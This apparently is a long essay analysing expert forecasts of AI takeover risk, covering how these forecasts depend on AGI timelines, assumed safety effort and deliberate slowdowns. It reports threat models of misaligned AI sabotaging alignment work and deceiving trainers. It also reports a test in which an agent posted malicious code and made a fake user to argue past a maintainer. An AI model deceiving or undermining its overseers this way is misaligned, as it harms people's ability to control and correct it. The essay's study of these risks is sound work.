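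Kokotajlo accepts part of this argument. If only humans did the research, he thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough. He is more hopeful about a decade in which people first build trustworthy AI researchers and then use them. Developers would start by having AIs from different companies monitor one another, then adjust the training until they had expert-level systems that were honest in practice, though not provably honest in every situation. He imagines a billion such systems thinking at 100 times human speed. Within a few years, they might solve the harder problem of making alignment hold for much smarter successors.

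The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, disputes both the need to hurry and the prospect of trustworthy AI helpers. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* notes that researchers are already doing useful alignment work on existing models, so they don't have to rush ahead to see what the problem looks like. By Kokotajlo's account, people at MIRI also expect the sequence to fail near the start, when decision makers approve an AI that only seems aligned, in which case a billion fast AI researchers would sabotage the work instead of helping with it.

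Kokotajlo and MIRI disagree about when time is most useful. If Kokotajlo is right, the most valuable years come after AI reaches expert level and before it far exceeds that level, so AGI in 2028 followed by ten careful years at expert level would be safer than AGI in 2038 followed by a three-month leap to superintelligence. If MIRI is right that people will fail to recognise a misaligned expert-level AI, they need the years before AGI to learn how to recognise one.

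*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* applies reasoning like Kokotajlo's to a developer whose ability to slow down is limited. It recommends accepting some risk of losing control at earlier stages to leave more time for making the eventual handover of work to AIs safe. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) also sorts strategies partly by how much time they leave for safety work. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, action by the US government one to three years, and a leading company's head start only two to nine months.

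### How expectations changed in 2026

In November 2026, a study of Anthropic led several forecasters to expect AGI to arrive sooner and to lead to superintelligence faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was accelerating the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

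Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and said it would not be surprised if the true pace were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

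Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the central estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative.

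Some acceleration has causes other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR also thought that other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. Suppose software used to supply two of every three units of progress. If the pace doubles to six units and computing power still supplies one, software must supply five, or 2.5 times its old contribution. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so speeding up their labour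 alone has a limited effect. In Cotra's simple model, speeding up software progress two to three times requires speeding up labour four to nine times. Because the easiest improvements run out first, she guesses that the speed-up in labour is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

If better AI keeps speeding up research, and faster research keeps producing better AI, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, the part a sceptic would most want to see.

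Kokotajlo's group had been revising its forecasts all year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later corrected to 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, which they define as the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave new dates for the same milestone in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

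| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

METR's estimate brought their forecasts closer together. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. This milestone is narrower than AGI, but they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

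They calculated that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without help from AI. In August, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive.

The 2027 forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the August dates also assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. An estimate of overall risk also has to include the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. This adjustment matters especially for this group because they published their forecast partly to argue for a slowdown.

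Other forecasters expect slower progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He noted that small differences in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when a milestone arrives. One of the AI Futures Project's own simple methods, which extends the speed-ups that staff report, gives a date of mid-2028, though staff may exaggerate those speed-ups. In his debate with Kokotajlo, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI progress would explode before 2029 and produce AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave far more time for research and government action than the 2027 forecast does.

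If METR is right about the cause of the acceleration, that cause affects both when AGI arrives and how risky its arrival would be. AI that does AI research brings AGI closer, and it would also shorten the time between AGI and superintelligence. A forecaster who expects earlier AGI for this reason should also expect less time to notice and fix failures. A forecaster who expects it earlier because companies have bought more chips has less reason to change their estimate of the time between AGI and superintelligence. Likewise, delaying AGI by a year does not by itself lengthen that time.

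### Estimates tied to a date

Researchers often say that early AGI would be worse, but they seldom publish separate probabilities for different arrival dates. The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy contests, for example, asked about AGI by 2070, so a single answer covered both AGI in 2028 and AGI in 2069.

A forecaster's overall risk estimate can rise when timelines shorten, even if their view of the danger at each date stays the same. Beckstead's 2022 timeline gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and about 40% by 2070, so AGI arrived after 2043 in half of the futures behind his 15% risk estimate. Suppose he had put the risk at 20% if AGI arrived by 2043 and 10% if it arrived later. If he then became convinced that AGI would arrive before 2043, his overall estimate would rise from 15% to 20%.

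MIRI's *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if "smarter-than-human AI is developed this decade", though it gives no probability. It also predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". The second prediction has no date, which suggests that MIRI's researchers mention this decade mainly because they don't expect the methods to improve enough by then. Mowshowitz, writing after METR's assessment, says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027.

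Kokotajlo comes closer to a numerical comparison, although he compares ways of managing the transition, not arrival dates. He thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on people under current racing conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% under the decade-long agreement he proposes. That agreement would also bring transparency and government oversight, so the difference between the two estimates doesn't measure the effect of time alone.

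Christiano's figures allow a rough estimate of takeover risk if superintelligence arrives very soon. In the same interview, he put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1% and gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. Dividing 10% by one third gives a 30% risk of takeover if it arrives that soon. The true conditional figure could be higher, because a slowdown might make arrival less likely than one in three, and a takeover might come after the year ended. In 2023, when he expected more time, he put the risk of takeover at 22%. He treats his estimates as good to only half a significant figure, which is too imprecise to distinguish 22% from 30%. Most of the increase in his short-term estimate could therefore come from expecting superintelligence sooner, with little change in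 how dangerous he thinks it would be.

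## How much safety work do the figures assume?

Extra years before AGI lower the risk only if people use them well, so a risk estimate also depends on how much safety work the forecaster expects people to do. Most published estimates assume some safety work without saying how much. Rohin Shah gave a well-known figure that excludes part of this work. In August 2019, the research group AI Impacts interviewed Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, about why he was fairly optimistic.

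### Shah's 90%

Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, asked Shah how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah said 80 to 90%. He worried that 90% was far too confident for something nobody can predict, then said it still felt more like 90%. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) contains the transcript and a summary with a more careful wording of the figure. Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (October 2019) gives a shorter version. Shah used another wording in his newsletter about five months after the interview.

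| Where the 90% appears | Whose work is missing | What probably won't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bergal's question | "us doing safety research or something like that" | things going badly |
| AI Impacts' summary | current longtermists | AI causing human extinction by working against people |
| Bergal's article | not stated | AI systems being unsafe |
| Shah's newsletter | longtermists | existential catastrophe from AI |

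In an online discussion of Bergal's article, one reader complained that the question, the summary and the article meant different things. If the 90% held for all of them, the reader pointed out, there would be almost no chance of AI causing a disaster short of extinction. Shah thought the wording in AI Impacts' summary was the best of the three. It covers only AI systems that pursue goals of their own against humanity, which was all he had been thinking about in the interview. Asked about other kinds of existential disaster, he said he could imagine answering above 90% or close to 0%, depending on what counts as people's "actual" values. His newsletter later used broader wording than the one he had endorsed.

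He also told readers not to take the number too seriously. On another day he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%. His number was far from the philosopher Will MacAskill's, but when they talked, they found that they agreed on most things except how to combine them into one figure.

The wording Shah endorsed excludes only further work by longtermists, and his optimism depends on everyone else continuing theirs. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and he expected ordinary AI researchers to fix the causes instead of hiding the symptoms. His example was fairness, which many researchers took up once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Shah's remaining 10% is therefore his estimate of the risk if most of the field works on safety and the small longtermist community does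 nothing more. Bergal's shorter version, "safe without additional intervention", makes him sound more optimistic than he was.

Shah's figure depends heavily on progress being gradual. He said that if AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70%, a number he trusted even less than his others. To be consistent with his overall estimate of 10%, he can give such a jump at most about a one in seven chance, since 70% of one seventh is 10%.

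Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he said that catastrophic misalignment is plausible but probably won't happen, and that he has seen no argument strong enough to make him expect it by default. He gave the example of developers accidentally rewarding a model for deceiving them. They train models on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, so the model should learn to cheat for a good score at the end of the task, which is very different from wanting to take over the world. He grants that the habit might spread to longer-term goals. He also doesn't find the good behaviour of current models very reassuring, because the problems that first worried him arise when AI becomes too clever for people to check.

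Shah's forecast assumes plenty of effort on safety. He expects developers to foresee many of the problems and deal with them by ordinary methods, and his own team does some of that work. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, nevertheless introduces him as an exception among AI safety researchers, most of whom expect disaster "without a massive effort". In 2019 Shah gave a figure for a future without further help from longtermists, whereas in the later interview he described the future he actually expects, with everyone's work included. He could therefore have become more worried about the underlying danger in between without contradicting himself.

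### Christiano's figures without effort

Christiano came closer to estimating the same risk both with and without people's efforts to reduce it. His headline figures from April 2023 already allow for those efforts. One reader suggested splitting such figures into the risk if AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective, and the chance that governments and companies respond well enough. This reader put the first at 95% or more.

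Christiano replied that with "no policy effort whatsoever" he would perhaps put the chance of takeover at 50%, compared with 22% given realistic efforts. His estimate was far below 95% because the problem might be easy enough for companies to solve on their own, either because they wanted to make a good product or because their staff and leaders were moderately concerned. He imagined a world where governments would pass few new laws about AI, but police forces and armies could still buy AI systems and use them to enforce existing laws.

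He then corrected himself, putting the chance of takeover by systems that humans build at "more like 50%" if nobody tries to avoid it and 15% with realistic efforts. If people went on making no effort indefinitely, he thought eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

| Effort | Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic efforts | any AI takeover | 22% |
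| No policy effort | any AI takeover | about 50% (first answer) |
| Realistic efforts | takeover by systems humans build | 15% |
| No effort to avoid takeover | takeover by systems humans build | about 50% (corrected answer) |
| No effort, indefinitely | eventual takeover, if nothing else goes wrong | perhaps 80–90% |

His first answer assumed only that there was no policy, while his correction assumed that nobody tried to avoid takeover at all. The correction also left out takeover by smarter AIs that human-built systems go on to create, so his figure for any takeover without such efforts must be above 50%. His headline numbers imply that when human-built systems don't take over, their successors do about 8% of the time. If the same rate applied to the 50% of no-effort cases in which human-built systems don't take over, it would add 4 percentage points, for a total of 54%. The true addition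 would probably be larger, since nobody would be trying to prevent takeover by the successors either.

Effort removes 70% of the risk if we compare 15% with 50%, and 56% if we compare 22% with Christiano's first answer of 50%. The difference means little, because both 22% and 50% round to 30% at the precision he claimed for his numbers. He clearly believes that effort helps, and probably that it helps a lot.

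The reader who had said 95% replied that the figure was for a different question, how likely catastrophe is if people try to govern AI but their efforts are insufficient for how hard the problem really is. Under that condition the figure is very high almost by definition, since only luck can save people whose efforts are insufficient. Christiano's 50% includes futures in which little effort is needed. Christiano still thought they really disagreed. He had "very little idea" how serious a problem takeover would be, and suggested that someone confident it would be hard to fix might reasonably double his figures, which would raise the 22% to 44%.

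### Whose work should a forecaster take away?

Christiano warned that a world with "no effort" on safety doesn't seem to be "a fully coherent counterfactual". He found it hard even to separate voluntary measures by companies from government regulation. A forecaster who wants to estimate the risk without safety work has to say which work to exclude, and companies would pay anyway for much of the work that might prevent a takeover.

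Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows why a no-effort world is hard to define. In this method, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Christiano helped invent it, as 80,000 Hours notes, and developers later used it to turn raw language models into helpful chatbots. If a forecaster leaves the method out of the no-effort world because an alignment researcher worked on it, that world may also lack the products that paid for much of the later race to AGI. But if the forecaster keeps it in, the baseline already contains alignment work.

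The motive behind a piece of work doesn't settle whether it should count as safety work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *Success without dignity* that companies might invest heavily in accurate training feedback for reasons unrelated to human extinction. They might also pay people to provoke bad behaviour from their models and then train it away, because a model that misbehaves in public can get its maker sued. Suppose a company runs the same test in two scenarios, in one because a researcher is worried about a takeover and in the other because a lawyer is worried about lawsuits. An estimate that left out only the work done to prevent a takeover would exclude the researcher's test and keep the lawyer's, although both find the same faults.

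A forecaster could avoid guessing at motives by assuming that nobody does any work to make AI do what people want. But then the AI would be useless, companies couldn't sell it, and they might never build a system capable of taking over. A scenario in which nobody ever makes an effort on safety is also hard to imagine, because people would have to watch AI systems cause one serious accident after another and do nothing, despite having the power to stop them.

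The assumption is clearer when it removes particular people, as in AI Impacts' summary of Shah. Such a scenario was also easier to imagine in 2019, when fewer people with these concerns held senior jobs at AI companies. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the most useful outside research for Google DeepMind has probably been Redwood Research's work on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its developers. In the medium term, he expects Google to rely on such arguments to show that its Gemini models are safe to use internally. Anyone answering his old question in 2026 would have to imagine Google without Redwood's research or Shah himself, then guess who Google would have hired instead and what that person would have thought of.

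Commercial motives also do more to fix some faults than others. A company fixes rude or false answers because they lose it customers, but it loses no customers over a model that behaves perfectly until it is strong enough to resist correction. Christiano's 50% and Shah's 10% therefore depend heavily on whether dangerous faults will resemble the ones customers notice, or at least show up in small ways first. Someone who expects dangerous faults to stay hidden should assume that commercial work will reduce the risk much less, and set the baseline higher.

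### How other estimates handle effort

Toby Ord is more explicit than most about what his figures assume. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the risk from unaligned AI over the next century at about 1 in 10, and explains that his estimates allow for the efforts he expects humanity to make as the dangers grow. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* discusses this figure along with his others. Ord compares the total risk from all causes to Russian roulette. He thinks humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, but will probably remove one before pulling the trigger, and might just manage to remove both.

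Ord expects our response to halve the total risk, from about 33% (two bullets in six chambers) to about 17% (one bullet). He applies the comparison to all existential risks together, including engineered diseases and nuclear war as well as AI, so doubling his 10% for AI doesn't reliably give his no-effort figure for AI. That figure would still be 10% if people's efforts reduced only the other risks, and nearly 30% if they reduced only the risk from AI.

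Ord later distinguished two reasons for lowering an estimate. Climate policy has cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which reduced the risk. Scientists have also found evidence that the climate is less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, which suggests the risk was always smaller than they thought. If a researcher's overall figure for alignment risk falls from 20% to 12%, the cause could likewise be useful new work or a discovery that the problem is easier than it looked. A no-effort baseline helps to tell these apart, because only the discovery would lower it.

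In a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked directly about the risk from too little safety research. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* gives his wording. His first question asked how likely it was that the future would lose a very large part of its potential value because people had not done "enough technical AI safety research". The second asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. He sent the survey to about 117 people and 44 answered. Bensinger warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied.

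A catastrophe counts towards Bensinger's first question only if more research would have prevented it. The answer therefore measures the value of work that people fail to do, whereas the gap between Christiano's figures measures the value of work he expects them to do. Suppose a researcher's baseline is 50% and their overall estimate is 15%, and they think enough technical research would have prevented two thirds of the catastrophes that remain. The work they expect lowers the risk by 35 percentage points, and enough additional research would lower it by another 10, leaving 5 points that no amount of research would remove. This researcher would answer 10% to Bensinger's question, but their P(doom) could be reported elsewhere as 15% or 50%.

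Some respondents clearly distinguished between the two questions. One answered 30% to the first and 50% to the second, so at least 20 percentage points of that person's risk came from misaligned AI that more research would not have prevented. Someone who gave 10% to both admitted to not thinking too hard about the difference. A third gave 68% and 63% and explained that the higher figure included cases in which some people do enough research but others don't know about it, don't care or apply it wrongly. Such cases are a large category for anyone who agrees with Rohin Shah. In 80,000 Hours' 2023 interview *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he stressed that knowing how to align models is not enough, because managers at AI companies also have to pick the right methods and have the practical skill to use them.

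Writing in 2023, Karnofsky assumed that the groups focused on existential risk from misaligned AI would continue their work, but with "essentially no growth" in size or influence and no very surprising discoveries. Even then, he saw a better than 10% chance of avoiding takeover. He suggested this might happen if alignment proved easy for AI at roughly human level, so that safe systems came to outnumber dangerous ones. The safe systems could then do alignment research, look for flaws in other models and help persuade governments that the danger was real.

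Karnofsky also listed the main reasons people had given him for thinking this hopeless. AI might become far more capable than its supervisors before anyone had built safe human-level systems, or human-level ability might naturally come with ambitious goals. A few misaligned systems might also do enormous damage even if safe ones greatly outnumbered them. He thought each of these was less than 50% likely. If they were independent, each was just under 50% likely, and any one of them was enough to cause failure, all three would be false about one time in eight, which fits his "better than 10%". He gave only a lower limit for success, so his figure does not imply a 90% chance of takeover. He also assumed that the frozen field kept its existing knowledge, so the figure does not show what would have happened without that knowledge.

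A forecaster can also name the safety work they assume. In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research described his favourite plan for the case in which companies built very powerful AI soon. They would use AI to help people judge the model's answers, and would try hard to trick the model into revealing that it would seize power if it could. He put the chance of takeover at 10–20% if companies followed a plan like this and deployed the AI within ten years. He later regretted presenting the plan so calmly, since he found that much risk totally unacceptable. He thought people might aim for 1% with more coordination and a slower final stage. His estimate is easier to use than most because a reader can check whether companies are doing what it assumes.

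### Why the gap isn't the value of one more researcher

Christiano attributes the 35-percentage-point fall in his estimate, from 50% to 15%, to all attempts to avoid a takeover combined, including those by people who have not started yet. Somebody deciding whether to become an alignment researcher needs to know how much one extra person would change the risk. Dividing the 35 points by the number of people who work on the problem gives the average effect per person, which can be far from the effect of adding one more.

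Suppose the risk would be 50% with no researchers, and that research could lower it to 10% at best. Suppose also that each additional 500 researchers halve the part of the risk above 10%. With 1,500 researchers, that part falls from 40 points to 5, so the total risk is 15%, as in Christiano's figures. Those researchers have removed an average of 0.023 points each, but the next one would remove about 0.007, less than a third as much, because earlier researchers have already solved the easier problems.

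An additional person's work can also matter more than the average person's. Karnofsky thinks of the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, on which extra work achieves little when failure or success is nearly certain and a lot in between. Suppose a piece of work doubles the odds of success. If success is 50% likely, doubling the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 raises the chance to 67%. If success is only 1% likely, the same work raises it to about 2%, and if it is 99% likely, to about 99.5%. Karnofsky believes that we are somewhere in the middle, where moderate estimates also lie, so he considers small improvements unusually valuable now. The argument assumes that forecasters are uncertain because the outcome is finely balanced. If alignment is instead either very easy or nearly impossible and nobody knows which, a forecaster might still say 50%, but extra work would change little in either case.

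Different people's contributions may not add up to their combined effect either. Suppose a good outcome requires both a reliable alignment method and companies willing to use it, and each has a 50% chance. The chance of success is 25%. Removing either the researchers or the people who persuade companies lowers it to zero, so each group can claim all 25 points. Two teams looking for the same solution have the opposite problem. If each has an independent 50% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. Removing one team lowers that chance by only 25 points, while removing both lowers it by 75. Readers of Shah's newsletter raised a similar point about AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war. If each would ruin the future by itself, fixing only one looks worthless, although fixing all three would be enormously valuable.

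An estimate of what one group's extra work would achieve is more useful to that group than a comparison with no effort at all. In the same newsletter, Shah summarises an earlier interview in which Christiano thought that AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could bring the loss down to 5%. That 5-point difference is the effect of longtermists' work on top of what others would do anyway. But it covers at most thousands of careers' worth of work, and perhaps much less, so it doesn't show how much one more career would add.

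### What changes when AI does the research

One reader of Christiano's 2023 post asked how much more pessimistic he would become if every alignment researcher quit the next day and nobody replaced them. Christiano gave no number, but said his predictions were "not very related" to any alignment research then under way. They came mostly from uncertainty about the problem itself, including whether models would learn to deceive their trainers, whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would stay honest on hard ones, and how much intellectual work AI would be doing before it could take over.

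This fits with his much higher no-effort figure if he was counting mostly future effort. Companies, governments and new researchers would do more as the danger became clearer, and AI systems might do a large part of the technical work. His last uncertainty was about this help from AI, which can contribute more alignment work the longer it is useful for research before it becomes dangerous. Christiano's 22% therefore already allowed for some help from AI. A forecaster who lowers such a figure because AI can now do research risks counting the same help twice. The estimate should change only to the extent that AI turns out to be more or less helpful than the forecaster expected.

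The benefit of faster safety research also depends on how much AI development speeds up. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away, and researchers would do 1,000 person-years of safety work in that time. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, dangerous AI arrives after one year and the researchers have still done the equivalent of 1,000 person-years. If AI development is five times as fast but safety research is only twice as fast, they do the equivalent of 400. To do more than 1,000, companies would have to make safety research more than five times as fast, for example by giving it a larger share of their computing power.

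Shah expects alignment research to keep pace with work on making models more capable. He told 80,000 Hours that the alignment research he favours consists of noticing what goes wrong in current models, predicting what will go wrong in the next few, and fixing it with ordinary machine learning. The two kinds of work are very similar, so an AI that can do one should be able to do the other, "as long as you're willing to spend compute on it". He sees little need to prepare now for the stage when AI does alignment research. He worries more about government, because officials need different skills and may not want to hand their work to AI.

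His argument is weakest for research that doesn't resemble the work of making models more capable. A developer can usually see within days whether a new training method has raised a test score, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will keep obeying once it could get away with disobeying. Even if AI produced thousands of proposals for solving that problem, people would still have to work out which ones to trust.

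Shah recorded the interview in December 2025, months before METR studied Anthropic. He said that AI progress looked like a straight line on a scale combining many tests, and that a bend in the line would be a sign of AI speeding up its own development. METR has since found a bend on a similar scale. This doesn't mean that Shah's 70% figure applies, because that figure was for a sudden leap in ability, and he has always said that gradual progress might still be fast in calendar time. But his optimism also depends on people having time to notice and correct failures, and faster progress gives them less time.

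Christiano is more pessimistic about the same trend. According to 80,000 Hours, he predicted in his November 2026 lectures that AI capabilities would improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research. His overall estimate has risen even though AI can now do far more safety work than it could in 2023, presumably because he expects this help to be too little or too late.

AI assistance may also change how much one more human researcher can contribute. Somebody who can direct a thousand AI researchers towards a neglected problem might achieve more than a team could in 2023. But if AI soon repeats a person's last three years of work in a week, that work will have added little, unless its results helped people decide whether to trust the AI. In June, Reed (2026) interviewed Geoffrey Irving about the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. Irving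 thinks that the plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, so methods that succeed on today's models might fail on superhuman ones, which matter most.

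## How do the figures change if laboratories and governments slow down?

Developers who doubt that their safety methods will work on smarter models could wait before building them. An overall risk estimate therefore depends on how likely the forecaster thinks they are to wait and how much he or she thinks waiting would help. Paul Christiano at least partly separated the two in the autumn of 2026 by giving one set of figures for the future he expects and another for a future in which developers go as fast as they can.

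### The condition on Christiano's coin flip

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the all-things-considered risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He said the numbers were meant to show roughly how big he thinks the problem is and were not based on a model.

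Christiano gave new figures in November, first in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and a week later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Wells reports that in the first lecture Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. He hoped the real risk was lower because governments would slow development sharply. Even then, he said, it "remains exceptionally high". On the podcast, he said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

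| Date (2026) | Period | Condition | Risk of losing control to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 9 | one year | all things considered | 4% |
| September 9 | three years | all things considered | 15% |
| November 9 | three years | development continues as rapidly as possible | about 50% |
| November 9 | three years | governments brake hard | "exceptionally high" |
| November 16 | one year | none stated | nearer 10% than 1% |
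| November 16 | one year | full speed, without precautions that would significantly slow developers | "significantly more" than 10% |

Later accounts of Christiano's 50% estimate changed or omitted parts of its wording. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) kept the three years but changed the condition to laboratories failing "to take proactive steps". A company could take many proactive steps, such as hiring more safety researchers, without slowing down. Under Christiano's condition, the odds would still be even if every company did this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, kept the condition, "if we press ahead as fast as we can", but left out the three years. The 50% also differs from an estimate that assumes no safety work, since people can do a great deal of it while racing.

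The one-year figure is less precise than headlines suggest. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes the board member exactly as placing the risk nearer to 10% than to 1%, but the title turns that comparison into an estimate. Measured by ratios, any figure above about 3% fits the comparison, including the 4% he had given in September.

His three-year figures are harder to reconcile. If full speed carries a 50% risk and is 30% likely, it alone adds 15 percentage points to the overall risk. An overall estimate of 15% would then leave no risk for the slower futures, which he also considers very dangerous. So in November he either thought full speed quite unlikely or had raised his overall three-year estimate well above 15%. The second seems more likely, because he told the Toronto audience that the previous three to six months had been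 "extremely alarming" to people following the field closely.

Christiano does not expect AI progress to slow down by itself in time to help. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* that Christiano told his audience the current pace cannot last forever, but that there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown within four years. His coin-flip estimate covers only three years, so any slowdown that lowers it has to be deliberate.

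### Many pairs of figures average to 10%

If Christiano's one-year risk is exactly 10% and developers are equally likely to go at full speed or to slow down, the risk could be 18% at full speed and 2% with a slowdown. These two figures are illustrative and don't come from Christiano, and other pairs would also average 10%.

| Chance of full speed | Risk at full speed | Risk with a slowdown | Average | Difference a slowdown makes |
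|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 2% | 10% | 16 points |
| 50% | 13% | 7% | 10% | 6 points |
| 80% | 12% | 2% | 10% | 10 points |
| 30% | 17% | 7% | 10% | 10 points |

To decide whether a slowdown is worthwhile, a government needs the last column, which it can't calculate from the 10%. A slowdown removes almost nine tenths of the full-speed risk in the first row and less than half in the second.

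Christiano's other remarks narrow the choice a little. He put the full-speed risk at "significantly more" than 10%, which rules out pairs such as 10.5% and 9.5%, where slowing down would hardly matter. His coin-flip remark suggests an upper limit. A 50% risk spread evenly over three years is about 21% a year, because a 79% chance of escape each year gives roughly a 50% chance of escaping all three. He said that much of the risk lies beyond the first year, so his full-speed figure for that year is probably below 21%. His view that the danger stays exceptionally high even if governments slow down fits a slowdown risk of 7% better than one of 2%, although he was talking about three years.

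His one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year assumes that nobody slows down, so it should be combined with the full-speed risk rather than his overall 10%. Dividing 18% by one third gives a 54% risk of takeover if superintelligence arrives that soon, and dividing 13% gives 39%. Using the overall 10% would give 30%.

### What a slowdown is supposed to prevent

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes three factors in developing AI safely: progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risks, and "capability restraint", which means holding back the development of more powerful AI. Restraint works largely by allowing more time for the other two.

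Most current proposals target the intelligence explosion, the stage of development in which AI systems improve AI research and the research produces better AI systems. In his September statement, Christiano wrote that the first six months after companies fully automate AI research could bring more progress in algorithms than the period since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. The Transformer was almost a decade old, so the pace would be nearly 20 times the historical one. A three-month safety investigation would then span almost five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and its results would describe a system the company had long since replaced.

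*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's account of a test that year by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second, fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. Christiano worries that training agents to maximise reward may lead them to undermine human control. At today's pace, developers can study a case like this and change their training before they build many more generations of models. An intelligence explosion would leave them little time to find out whether the change had worked.

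People who favour slowing down want different things. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* discusses a letter whose signers mostly want to prevent an extreme acceleration and would accept progress at least as fast as their opponents have in mind. It quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and "pacing" to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes the biggest question in that debate as whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

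Any estimate that begins "if we slow down" depends on what the forecaster means by slowing down. A forecaster who imagines a complete halt to frontier training may give a much lower risk than one who imagines companies continuing at their 2025 pace. Christiano's condition in Toronto, that governments slow development sharply, could mean either.

### AI 2040: Plan A

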